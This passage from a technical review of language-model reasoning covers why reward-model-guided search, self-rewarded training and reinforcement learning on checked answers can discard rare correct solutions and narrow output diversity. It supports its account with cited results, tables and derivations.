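| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search lost much more on hard problems than on the easiest ones. On problems unlike the training data, the loss was clearly larger with the outcome value model but hardly any larger with the process reward model.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues traced the failed searches that used the outcome value model, with K = 64 and b = 8. They completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated a valid partial solution at every step, but at some step the value model ranked all the valid ones too low to survive. Selection was clearly the main problem, although the labels are imperfect,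 because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck and a sound but difficult one can fail every time.

The failures also happened most often at steps where few of the candidates were valid, as is usual for a rare line of reasoning. With up to 256 candidates for the first step, valid ones turned up on more problems, but the scorer's success at keeping one barely rose and sometimes fell. Choosing nearly uniformly at random kept at least one valid partial solution more often than ranking did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 on levels missing from training. This is likely because the scorer makes the same mistake on similar candidates, so the top eight can all be wrong.

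Like any pass@k comparison, this one depends on an outside check that can later pick out the correct solution, so someone without one may still prefer the search. The models are also small and old, and Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or scorers trained on more data.

### Newer tests of pruning

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the process reward model made for it. The paper scored one final answer per problem on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Its baseline was best-of-N, which completes all N attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

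| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote among 8 attempts | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7% |
| Step-level beam search, b = 4 | 71.9% |
| Any of 8 attempts correct | 79.8% |

No search that pruned midway beat best-of-8, although the searches generated many more tokens. The scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution, where pruning does the most damage. Their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

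Other results are more favourable to pruning. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is for a model and is low for familiar text. The other was a process reward model. They widened the beam from one path to four, which meant 16 candidates at each step:

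| Model | Change with perplexity | Change with process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

A good learned scorer can therefore make search worthwhile, at least up to this width. Dalal and colleagues also explain why a wider search can backfire. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and each score contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise alone. Search is likely to help only while this bonus is smaller than Δ, which gives a largest useful pool of

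n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. These limits are conservative because beam search keeps several candidates and more than one may be correct. But the formula assumes that the errors are random. If a scorer consistently underrates some kind of reasoning, its scores give a correct candidate of that kind an advantage smaller than Δ. That advantage may even be negative, in which case no pool size is safe.

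*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* compares step-level beam search with best-of-N for two small models, on four tests and at two budgets. Beam search, which prunes partial solutions, won five of the 16 comparisons, tied two and lost nine. Four of the five wins came from the weaker model at the larger budget, so pruning doesn't always do worse as the search grows. Those wins are hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, which implies that noisy scores do the most harm when the generator is weak, because most of its candidates are wrong.

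### Self-checking of complete attempts

The main counterexample to Yu and colleagues' result is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Gemini, in which the model graded its own finished answers. With 200 attempts per problem, the model solved 135 of 200 mathematics problems from the LiveBench test when answers were chosen by self-grading, and 118 when they were chosen by voting. On LiveBench's reasoning problems, it solved 97 of 140 with self-grading and 75 with voting. Accuracy with self-grading kept rising with more attempts after voting had levelled off.

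Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one correct attempt, the model became better at picking a correct one as the pool grew, even though having more wrong answers to reject should make checking harder. Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality, so a larger pool is more likely to include one that is careful and complete enough to check easily. The model can also compare attempts and look for errors where they disagree.

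Unlike step-level search, this method runs each of the 200 attempts to the end, so the scorer cannot discard a solution for an odd first step before it is clear where that step leads. If the checks disagree, the user can run more of them. This takes a lot of compute, since the main experiment used 50 checks per attempt, or 10,000 per problem.

In the AggLM experiments, the 72-billion-parameter scorer scored only complete attempts and still did worse than a simple vote on three of the four contests. Self-checking may help newer models less. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from accepting or rejecting their own answers. These models often check themselves while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses but only 1–2% of those from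 some older families. However, the study used single verdicts, so it did not test the repeated checks and comparisons that worked for Gemini.

### Do scorers penalise unfamiliar reasoning?

A scorer might reject unusual correct reasoning because the scorer makes more mistakes on hard problems, where such reasoning is more often needed. Or it might mark reasoning down for being unfamiliar. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to hold correctness fixed and vary how familiar the text is to the scorer.

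Studies of language models as judges offer related evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. The study could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, but most of the open models it tested favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, and by similar amounts whether or not they had written it. That suggests a preference for familiar text in general. However, the judges were mostly early models, and the study compared them against human taste because open conversation rarely has one correct answer. The lack of a single correct answer is also a problem when models judge research ideas.

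Later work suggests that familiarity is at most a partial explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and the relative perplexity of two answers, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges no longer significantly preferred their own work after controls for its quality and each judge's severity. But changing only the author label shifted the scores of identical work, which familiarity cannot explain.

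The evidence is stronger for answers known to be wrong. Lu and colleagues found that the more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

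If a scorer rates familiar mistakes too highly, it can rank them above a correct but unfamiliar solution, even when it scores that solution fairly. The effect on the ranking can be the same as if it had scored the correct solution too low.

The closest test on reasoning known to be correct is *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking individual steps in difficult mathematics. As a verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate depended much less on which model wrote the solution. Gemini may have accepted fewer of GPT-5's steps because the reasoning was unfamiliar, but those steps could also have been harder to check, and the comparison does not measure how much probability the verifier assigned to each step.

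Such a gap would compound over a long solution. If a search discarded a solution as soon as the verifier rejected one step, and the verdicts were independent, a correct 20-step solution would survive about 23% of the time at the rate Gemini accepts its own steps, but only about 4% of the time at the rate it accepts GPT-5's.

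## Training on a model's own outputs without an outside check

Votes and scorers choose among a model's attempts without changing the model, whereas self-training updates it. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the software rewards or keeps the ones that score best on some signal from the model itself. Training makes those attempts more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

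STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an early version of this loop, had an outside check because it used problems with known answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the model could not solve a problem, it could write reasoning towards the given answer, and this reasoning then became training data. The methods in this section drop the known answers and rely on the model's own likelihood, confidence or agreement.

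### Rewarding likelihood

Suppose the reward for a response y is its log-likelihood under the starting model p. Developers usually also subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving the trained policy q too far from p. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(q) = E_q[log p(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)]

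and E_q means the average over responses drawn from q. Substituting the second expression into the first and collecting terms gives

J(q) = −β · E_q[log q(y) − (1 + 1/β) · log p(y)].

Now write α = 1 + 1/β, and let Z be the sum of p(y)^α over all responses, so that p^α / Z is a proper distribution. The objective becomes

J(q) = −β · KL(q ‖ p^α / Z) + β · log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, so the best policy makes the KL divergence zero:

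q(y) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z.

This is the power distribution that Karan and Du approximated by sampling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the result to connect the two approaches. For example, a penalty weight of 1/3 gives the exponent α = 4 from Karan and Du's experiments.

The formula also shows why self-approval adds no information about correctness. For any two responses a and b, the trained model has q(a)/q(b) = (p(a)/p(b))^α. Training increases the difference in likelihood between them but never reverses their order, so a correct response that started out less likely than a mistake becomes even less likely relative to it. Tomihari and Sato, following earlier work, describe the benefit of self-improvement as computational rather than statistical. Training may make good responses easier to sample, but it gives the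 model no new evidence about which ones are good.

If developers repeat the procedure, starting each round from the last trained model, a strong penalty slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because the exponents multiply. With β = 10, one round gives an exponent of only 1.1, but fifteen rounds give 1.1^15, or about 4.2.

Accuracy can still rise a great deal, but only if correct responses tend to be more likely than wrong ones, as with power sampling. Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights, which doesn't meet this condition. The likelihood of the model's responses rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

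They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power samples for 500 problems, without using the answers. Its accuracy on contest mathematics under ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At temperature 0.25 the trained model reached 72.2%, but the untrained model already scored 68.3%, so lowering the temperature alone would have produced most of the gain.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Another common reward is 1 for every rollout that ends in the most common answer and 0 for the rest. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of every majority-answer response by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the majority answer has probability m, it rises to

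m · e^(1/β) / (m · e^(1/β) + 1 − m).

Take the earlier voting example, in which one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. With β = 1 and enough votes to identify the most common answer reliably, repeated rounds would have this effect:

| Rounds of training | Common wrong answer | Correct answer | Chance that 100 attempts include a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | nearly 100% |
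| 1 | 54% | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 3% | 95% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Before training, an outside check could have found the correct answer among a handful of attempts, but after ten rounds it would usually find no correct answer in a hundred. Each step of real training gets only part of the way to the best policy, so the same change takes longer. He and colleagues prove that training still ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

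Majority rewards suppress an unusual derivation of a common answer less than likelihood rewards do. In theory, every response with the majority answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so the rare derivation keeps its share among them, but in practice chance can eliminate it. Dang, Baek and colleagues analyse a simplified case with several equally rewarded strategies and no KL penalty in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). Whichever strategy happens to come up more often is reinforced more, which makes it come up even more often. They prove that two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually put all the probability on one strategy. For one of the algorithms, they also prove that a KL penalty preserves the original proportions among these strategies, though it can't make them more even.

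### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested how long the benefits last. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy over 32 attempts at problems from three contests. At first, rewarding answers that agreed with the model's own majority answer matched or beat training on the true answers. With more training, this majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

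They also tried four confidence rewards and tuned the settings of each method separately. The failures differed:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced answers that were far too short, as in one of Talwar and colleagues' training runs.
- Two rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a model can predict repetition easily.
- Self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, declined slowly, as majority rewards did.

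Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Other experiments show the same overall pattern. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), training with confidence rewards at first matched or beat training with checked answers on some mathematics tests, but later pushed accuracy below the model's accuracy before this training. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little at any point. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in three Qwen models trained with majority rewards.

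*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an example of a collapsed model. After 846 training steps on science questions with rewards for matching the majority answer, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sucrose and one about a spinning wheel. All its rollouts agreed, so it earned the full reward each time. The correct answers, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, still appeared in its reasoning. The model could still derive them, but a search that compared only final answers would have missed both.

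A model's answers can become less varied well before it reaches that point. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found that the number of different answers per problem collapsed severely under majority rewards, while a softer reward kept it close to that of a model trained on true answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls the problem "selection-induced diversity collapse" and describes how repeated selection makes alternative correct solutions harder to recover.

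Later methods have reduced the decline. *Co-rewarding* takes the vote from a reworded version of the question, and its accuracy stayed stable. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) updates the model on only some responses and keeps more of the early gain. But according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without answers works is unsettled.

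### How much the starting model matters

These rewards amplify what a model already prefers, so the result should depend on how often its preferences are right. He et al. tested this by training the same small model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability per token as the reward. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

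Models differed widely in how long they lasted under majority rewards. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Another 1.5B model, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority rewards also gained more from training on true answers. Initial uncertainty was a poor predictor of how long a model would last, since the base models started with more varied outputs but collapsed sooner.

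Collapse also depended on the size of the training set. In runs of 600 steps, models always collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 32 or 128. He et al. think that with few problems the model memorises particular answers without changing its general behaviour much. This would explain why majority rewards often work when a model trains on the test questions without their answers. Training on the 40 questions of one contest raised accuracy on that contest and on another.

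Training a model on wrong majority answers can still raise its test scores. He et al. chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong, and trained on those answers. Scores on two other contests still improved. The model cannot have learned correct answers from this training, so the gain must have come from a more general effect, such as sharpening on other problems where it already favored the right answer. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were accurate.

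Self-judgement can do better when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking a proposed expression takes only arithmetic. He et al. rewarded a small model for answers it judged correct in a separate step. The instruction-trained version rose from just above 60% accuracy to over 80% without collapsing. Unlike a likelihood or a vote, this judgement came from a new calculation that could show the model's first preference was wrong, but few research questions are as easy to check as a Countdown answer.

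### Problems the model sets itself

Some systems generate the problems as well as the answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver trains on its majority answers. If a share s of the Solver's attempts give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when half of them do. The reward is reduced for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

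Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty misses two kinds of repetition. The Challenger can repeat questions from earlier rounds, because the penalty applies only to the current batch. It can also change the wording while testing the same skill, for example by replacing a question about chickens and rabbits with one about cars and wheels. The penalty fell during training even as both kinds of repetition rose. When GPT-4o compared new questions with similar earlier ones, it classified 71% as repeats at first and 84% later.

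Their system, R-Diverse, remembers earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare skills instead of wording, it has a model turn each question into a short program that solves it, with names such as "apples" replaced by variables, and then measures how similar the programs are. It also mixes some old questions into the Solver's training. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base:

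| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% |
| R-Zero after three rounds | 49.1% |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9% |
| R-Diverse after five rounds | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse without the memory | 49.6% |
| R-Diverse without the comparison of skills | 50.5% |

R-Zero lost almost everything it had gained, although the larger 8B model fell only from 54.7% to 53.1%. R-Zero and R-Diverse both label questions by majority vote, so the comparison suggests that narrow questions caused much of R-Zero's decline. However, the Solver trains for only 75 steps over five rounds. He et al. saw majority-vote rewards fail after as many as 1,000 steps, so R-Diverse may only have postponed this failure.

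Filtering by agreement also limits which questions the Solver is trained on. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) rewards rare types of question, but gives no reward when the agreement score is below 0.5 or above 0.9. The lower limit avoids training on many unreliable labels, but it also excludes questions on which the model's answers are split, where one answer might come from a correct but unusual approach and the others from mistakes.

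### Narrowing from imitation alone

Many self-training loops end with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. This can narrow the range of a model's responses even when people or other models wrote the examples and every example is correct.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 worked mathematics solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. To see why, they sampled 100 rollouts from Gemma for each grade-school test problem. As training went on, the rollouts became more similar in their answers, sequence of arithmetic operations and overall meaning, which showed the model settling on a single line of reasoning for each problem. More problems ended up with a success rate near 0% or near 100%, where extra attempts help little.

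Some of this loss occurred because the model repeated an answer when it could have produced a different one. Gemma solved at most 57% of the problems with two sampled attempts. Dang and colleagues estimate that it would have solved 76% if the two attempts had always been its two most probable distinct answers. Averaging the final weights with those from early in training raised both pass@1 and pass@k, so the narrowing was partly reversible.

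The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more varied problems, where pass@16 and pass@32 still rose, but more slowly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent collapse. But it allowed at most ten attempts, and some of its starting models had already been fine-tuned extensively.

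Board games make it easier to separate useful from unnecessary narrowing, because a program can list every best move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four versions of tic-tac-toe. One training set gave a single best move for each position, and the other gave every best move. Both sets had the same positions and the same number of examples. The researchers then sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game.

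A more accurate player must abandon bad moves, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. If a position has n legal moves, k of them best, and the model plays a best move with probability p, the greatest possible entropy in bits is

H_max = h(p) + p · log₂ k + (1 − p) · log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. A perfect player with three best moves could therefore have log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of entropy. One that always picks the same best move has none.

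The models trained on single moves lost much more entropy than their accuracy required, and lost most of it early, before they played well. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the maximum entropy possible at their level of accuracy. They were often less accurate when they answered directly, but when they reasoned first they were competitively accurate and kept some variety. Raising the temperature after single-move training restored little variety. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the diversity of play by 0.727 in the original model but by only 0.088 in the trained one. The games are tiny, but a self-training loop that keeps one favoured solution per problem also trains the model on this kind of narrow example.

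Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the effect through a full training process. They compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. The Think version first learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version continued from that stage with examples from more sources. Both then went through preference training, which favours the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. The table shows changes in the diversity of meaning, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

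| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The broader examples in Instruct's fine-tuning restored some of the variety Think had lost, but later stages removed it again. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, perhaps because training changed the model less. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of grade-school problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

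Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity again among correct responses only:

| Task | Loss from removing wrong responses | Loss that remains among correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 17% | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 36–43% | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 62% | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | over 90% | under 10% |

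In mathematics, more than half of the measured loss came from correct responses becoming less varied. The absolute change was small on grade-school problems, from about 1.7 distinct kinds of correct response in the base model to between 1.3 and 1.6 in the trained models. These figures describe only the text of the final response. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning that Think produced before its final response, so a model that reached the same answer by several methods could still have looked uniform.

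## How reinforcement learning on checked answers favours common solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an external check of the answer, so a common mistake gets no reward. If the reward came from the model's own judgement, training could strengthen that mistake. RLVR gives an unusual correct solution the same reward as a common one, but the unusual solution can still become rarer during training because the model produces it less often, so training reinforces it less often.

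### One step of training

In GRPO, the algorithm that Karan and Du compared with power sampling, the model writes a group of rollouts for each problem, often eight or sixteen. The outside check gives each rollout a reward R of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software then computes each rollout's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

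If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The update changes the model's weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, on one batch. The updated model then writes new rollouts.

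All correct rollouts in a group have the same advantage, whatever method they use. As Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, the reward therefore does not determine how a model should divide its probability among correct solutions. A model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over ten different correct solutions.

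### Why the common solution pulls ahead

The preference comes from the update. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model picks a whole solution at once. Each solution i has a score z_i, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i. If r_i is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, total accuracy is J = Σ p_i r_i. A small change in one score affects accuracy at the rate

∂J/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − J).

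Gradient training moves every score in proportion to this rate, so the scores of two correct solutions rise at p₁(1 − J) and p₂(1 − J). Since log(p₁/p₂) equals z₁ − z₂,

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a version of this for any rewards. As long as accuracy is below 100%, the odds keep moving towards the more common solution, because each correct rollout gets equal credit but the model writes more rollouts of the common one.

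Take a model that writes one correct solution 30% of the time, another 3% of the time, and wrong answers the other 67%. The log-ratio grows at 0.27 × 0.67, or about 0.18, so one step of size 1 moves the odds from 10:1 to about 12:1. The effect on the rare solution's own probability depends on how the wrong answers are distributed:

| | Before | After, if there is one wrong answer | After, if 67 wrong answers have 1% each |
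|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 30% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| Rare correct solution | 3% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answers | 67% | 57.5% | 62.7% |

A single step does little harm and can even help the rare solution slightly, but the damage builds up over many steps. Under this rule, the difference e^(−z₂) − e^(−z₁) never changes. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, the difference is 1/0.03 − 1/0.30 = 30. The rare solution's weight, e^(z₂), can then never exceed 1/30, only 11% above its starting value, while the common solution's weight can grow without limit. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds favouring the common solution over the rare one are about 130:1 with one wrong answer, which leaves the rare solution with a probability of 0.8%. With 67 wrong answers, the odds are about 1,800:1.

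*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this narrowing separately from the gain in accuracy. Its measure, the effective number of methods, is e raised to the entropy of the methods used in correct, valid rollouts only. It is 2 for two equally common methods. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones does not lower it. In the example with one wrong answer, the effective number falls from 1.36 to 1.05.

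Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but the factor 1 − J slows it as accuracy J rises, so a run that stops early may narrow its range of solutions only a little. GRPO weakens this slowing because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, this multiplies the rate of collapse by 1/√(J(1 − J)), which is about 2 at 33% accuracy and 10 at 99%.

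A real model has no separate score for each solution, so an update on one rollout also affects others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect among correct solutions to contest problems. Reinforcing one rollout tended to make others with the same method more likely, while rollouts with a different method gained little or became less likely. This suggests that the simple model describes competition between methods reasonably well, even though no two rollouts have the same wording.

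### What small groups add

A solution with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight rollouts only 7.7% of the time. In the other 92% of groups, it gets no direct reinforcement. It gets full credit when it appears, so small groups don't change the average drift much, but a training run may include each problem only a few times. Lochab and colleagues trained on each problem twice, with eight rollouts each time. A solution whose probability stayed at 1% would have a 15% chance of appearing at least once in those sixteen rollouts.

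Dang and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that chance can also create a preference where none existed. Lochab and colleagues showed the same effect in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with odds of 4:2:1, the initially most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When they started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run: the first output in three runs, the second in one and the third in one.

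### A KL penalty could keep the odds

Developers can add a KL penalty with weight β, as in self-training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under this penalty for any reward:

q(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p_ref is the model before training and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every correct solution gains by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them stay as they were. In the example with one wrong answer, β = 0.19 gives 99% accuracy, which allows a direct comparison:

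| | Before training | Best policy under the KL penalty | Gradient training without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 30% | 90% | 98.2% |
| Rare correct solution | 3% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answer | 67% | 1% | 1% |

Both policies are 99% accurate, but the rare solution is about twelve times as likely under the first. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward, as with likelihood rewards, means moving as close as possible to this best policy. A policy that favours common solutions more than the original odds do therefore scores worse.

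In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat these proportional gains as a cause of collapse, because the common solution gains more in absolute terms. That seems too harsh, because although the gap widens from 27 percentage points to 81, the rare solution becomes three times as likely, so repeated sampling finds it sooner.

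Their second cause, selection, does more harm. Training can reward only the correct solutions that appear among the rollouts. In a group of eight, the 30% solution appears 94% of the time and the 3% solution 22% of the time. If only the common one appears and training reaches the best policy for that sample, the rare solution falls to 0.05% at the same β. Real training takes a much smaller step on each batch, so one unlucky group has a far smaller effect.

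The penalty also gives less protection to methods that succeed less often. Huang and colleagues prove that when strategies differ enough in reward relative to β, even the optimal policy under the penalty puts nearly all the probability on one of them. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 60%, with β = 0.1. If training can change only how often the model chooses each method, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of e³, or about 20. If training can also make successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely within each method, the factor is only 1.5. Actual training presumably falls between the two.

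Many runs, including those of Lochab and colleagues, use no such penalty. Models lose rare solutions because training follows a gradient estimated from small samples, and they lose more the longer training runs. Rewarding correct answers does not in itself require a model to drop these solutions.

### Long training and falling entropy

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving most of its training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts. Further training on such problems can add little accuracy, but it can still make the model concentrate probability on the solutions it already produces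 most often.

Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training in two model families. This happened with GRPO, with two related algorithms, and with GRPO plus either of two penalties. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies, although their proof relies on idealised conditions.

Many researchers track narrowing by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which usually falls during RLVR. Lochab and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' explanation that entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are mostly ones that were already likely. This resembles the explanation for whole solutions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. Reinforcing successes therefore seems to narrow a model more than penalising failures does.

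The algorithm's settings also affect entropy. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can rise (the upper limit) or fall (the lower limit). *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, so developers can partly control entropy by adjusting the two. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the loss of entropy.

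Token entropy is only a rough measure of the loss of solutions. A model's wording can vary while its method stays the same, and some of the lost entropy came from mistakes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that the link between entropy and performance varied greatly across tasks.

### Which solutions disappear in Countdown

To measure exactly which solutions a model has lost, researchers need a complete list of the valid solutions. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a model can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program listed every valid solution to each test problem, counting trivial reorderings as the same solution.

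They studied two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained the first themselves with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. This run used one rollout per problem and no KL penalty. The second was a public series of checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from a GRPO run. Each version wrote 320 rollouts per problem:

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
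|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage rose at first because the untrained model rarely wrote answers in the required format. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two thirds.

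That fall overstates the loss of alternative solutions. Slightly more than half of it comes from 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but gave no readable answer to at step 275. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, coverage fell by about half, from 56.4% to 28.6%. This is the safer estimate, and it is close to the 43% fall in the GRPO run, where formatting stayed reliable.

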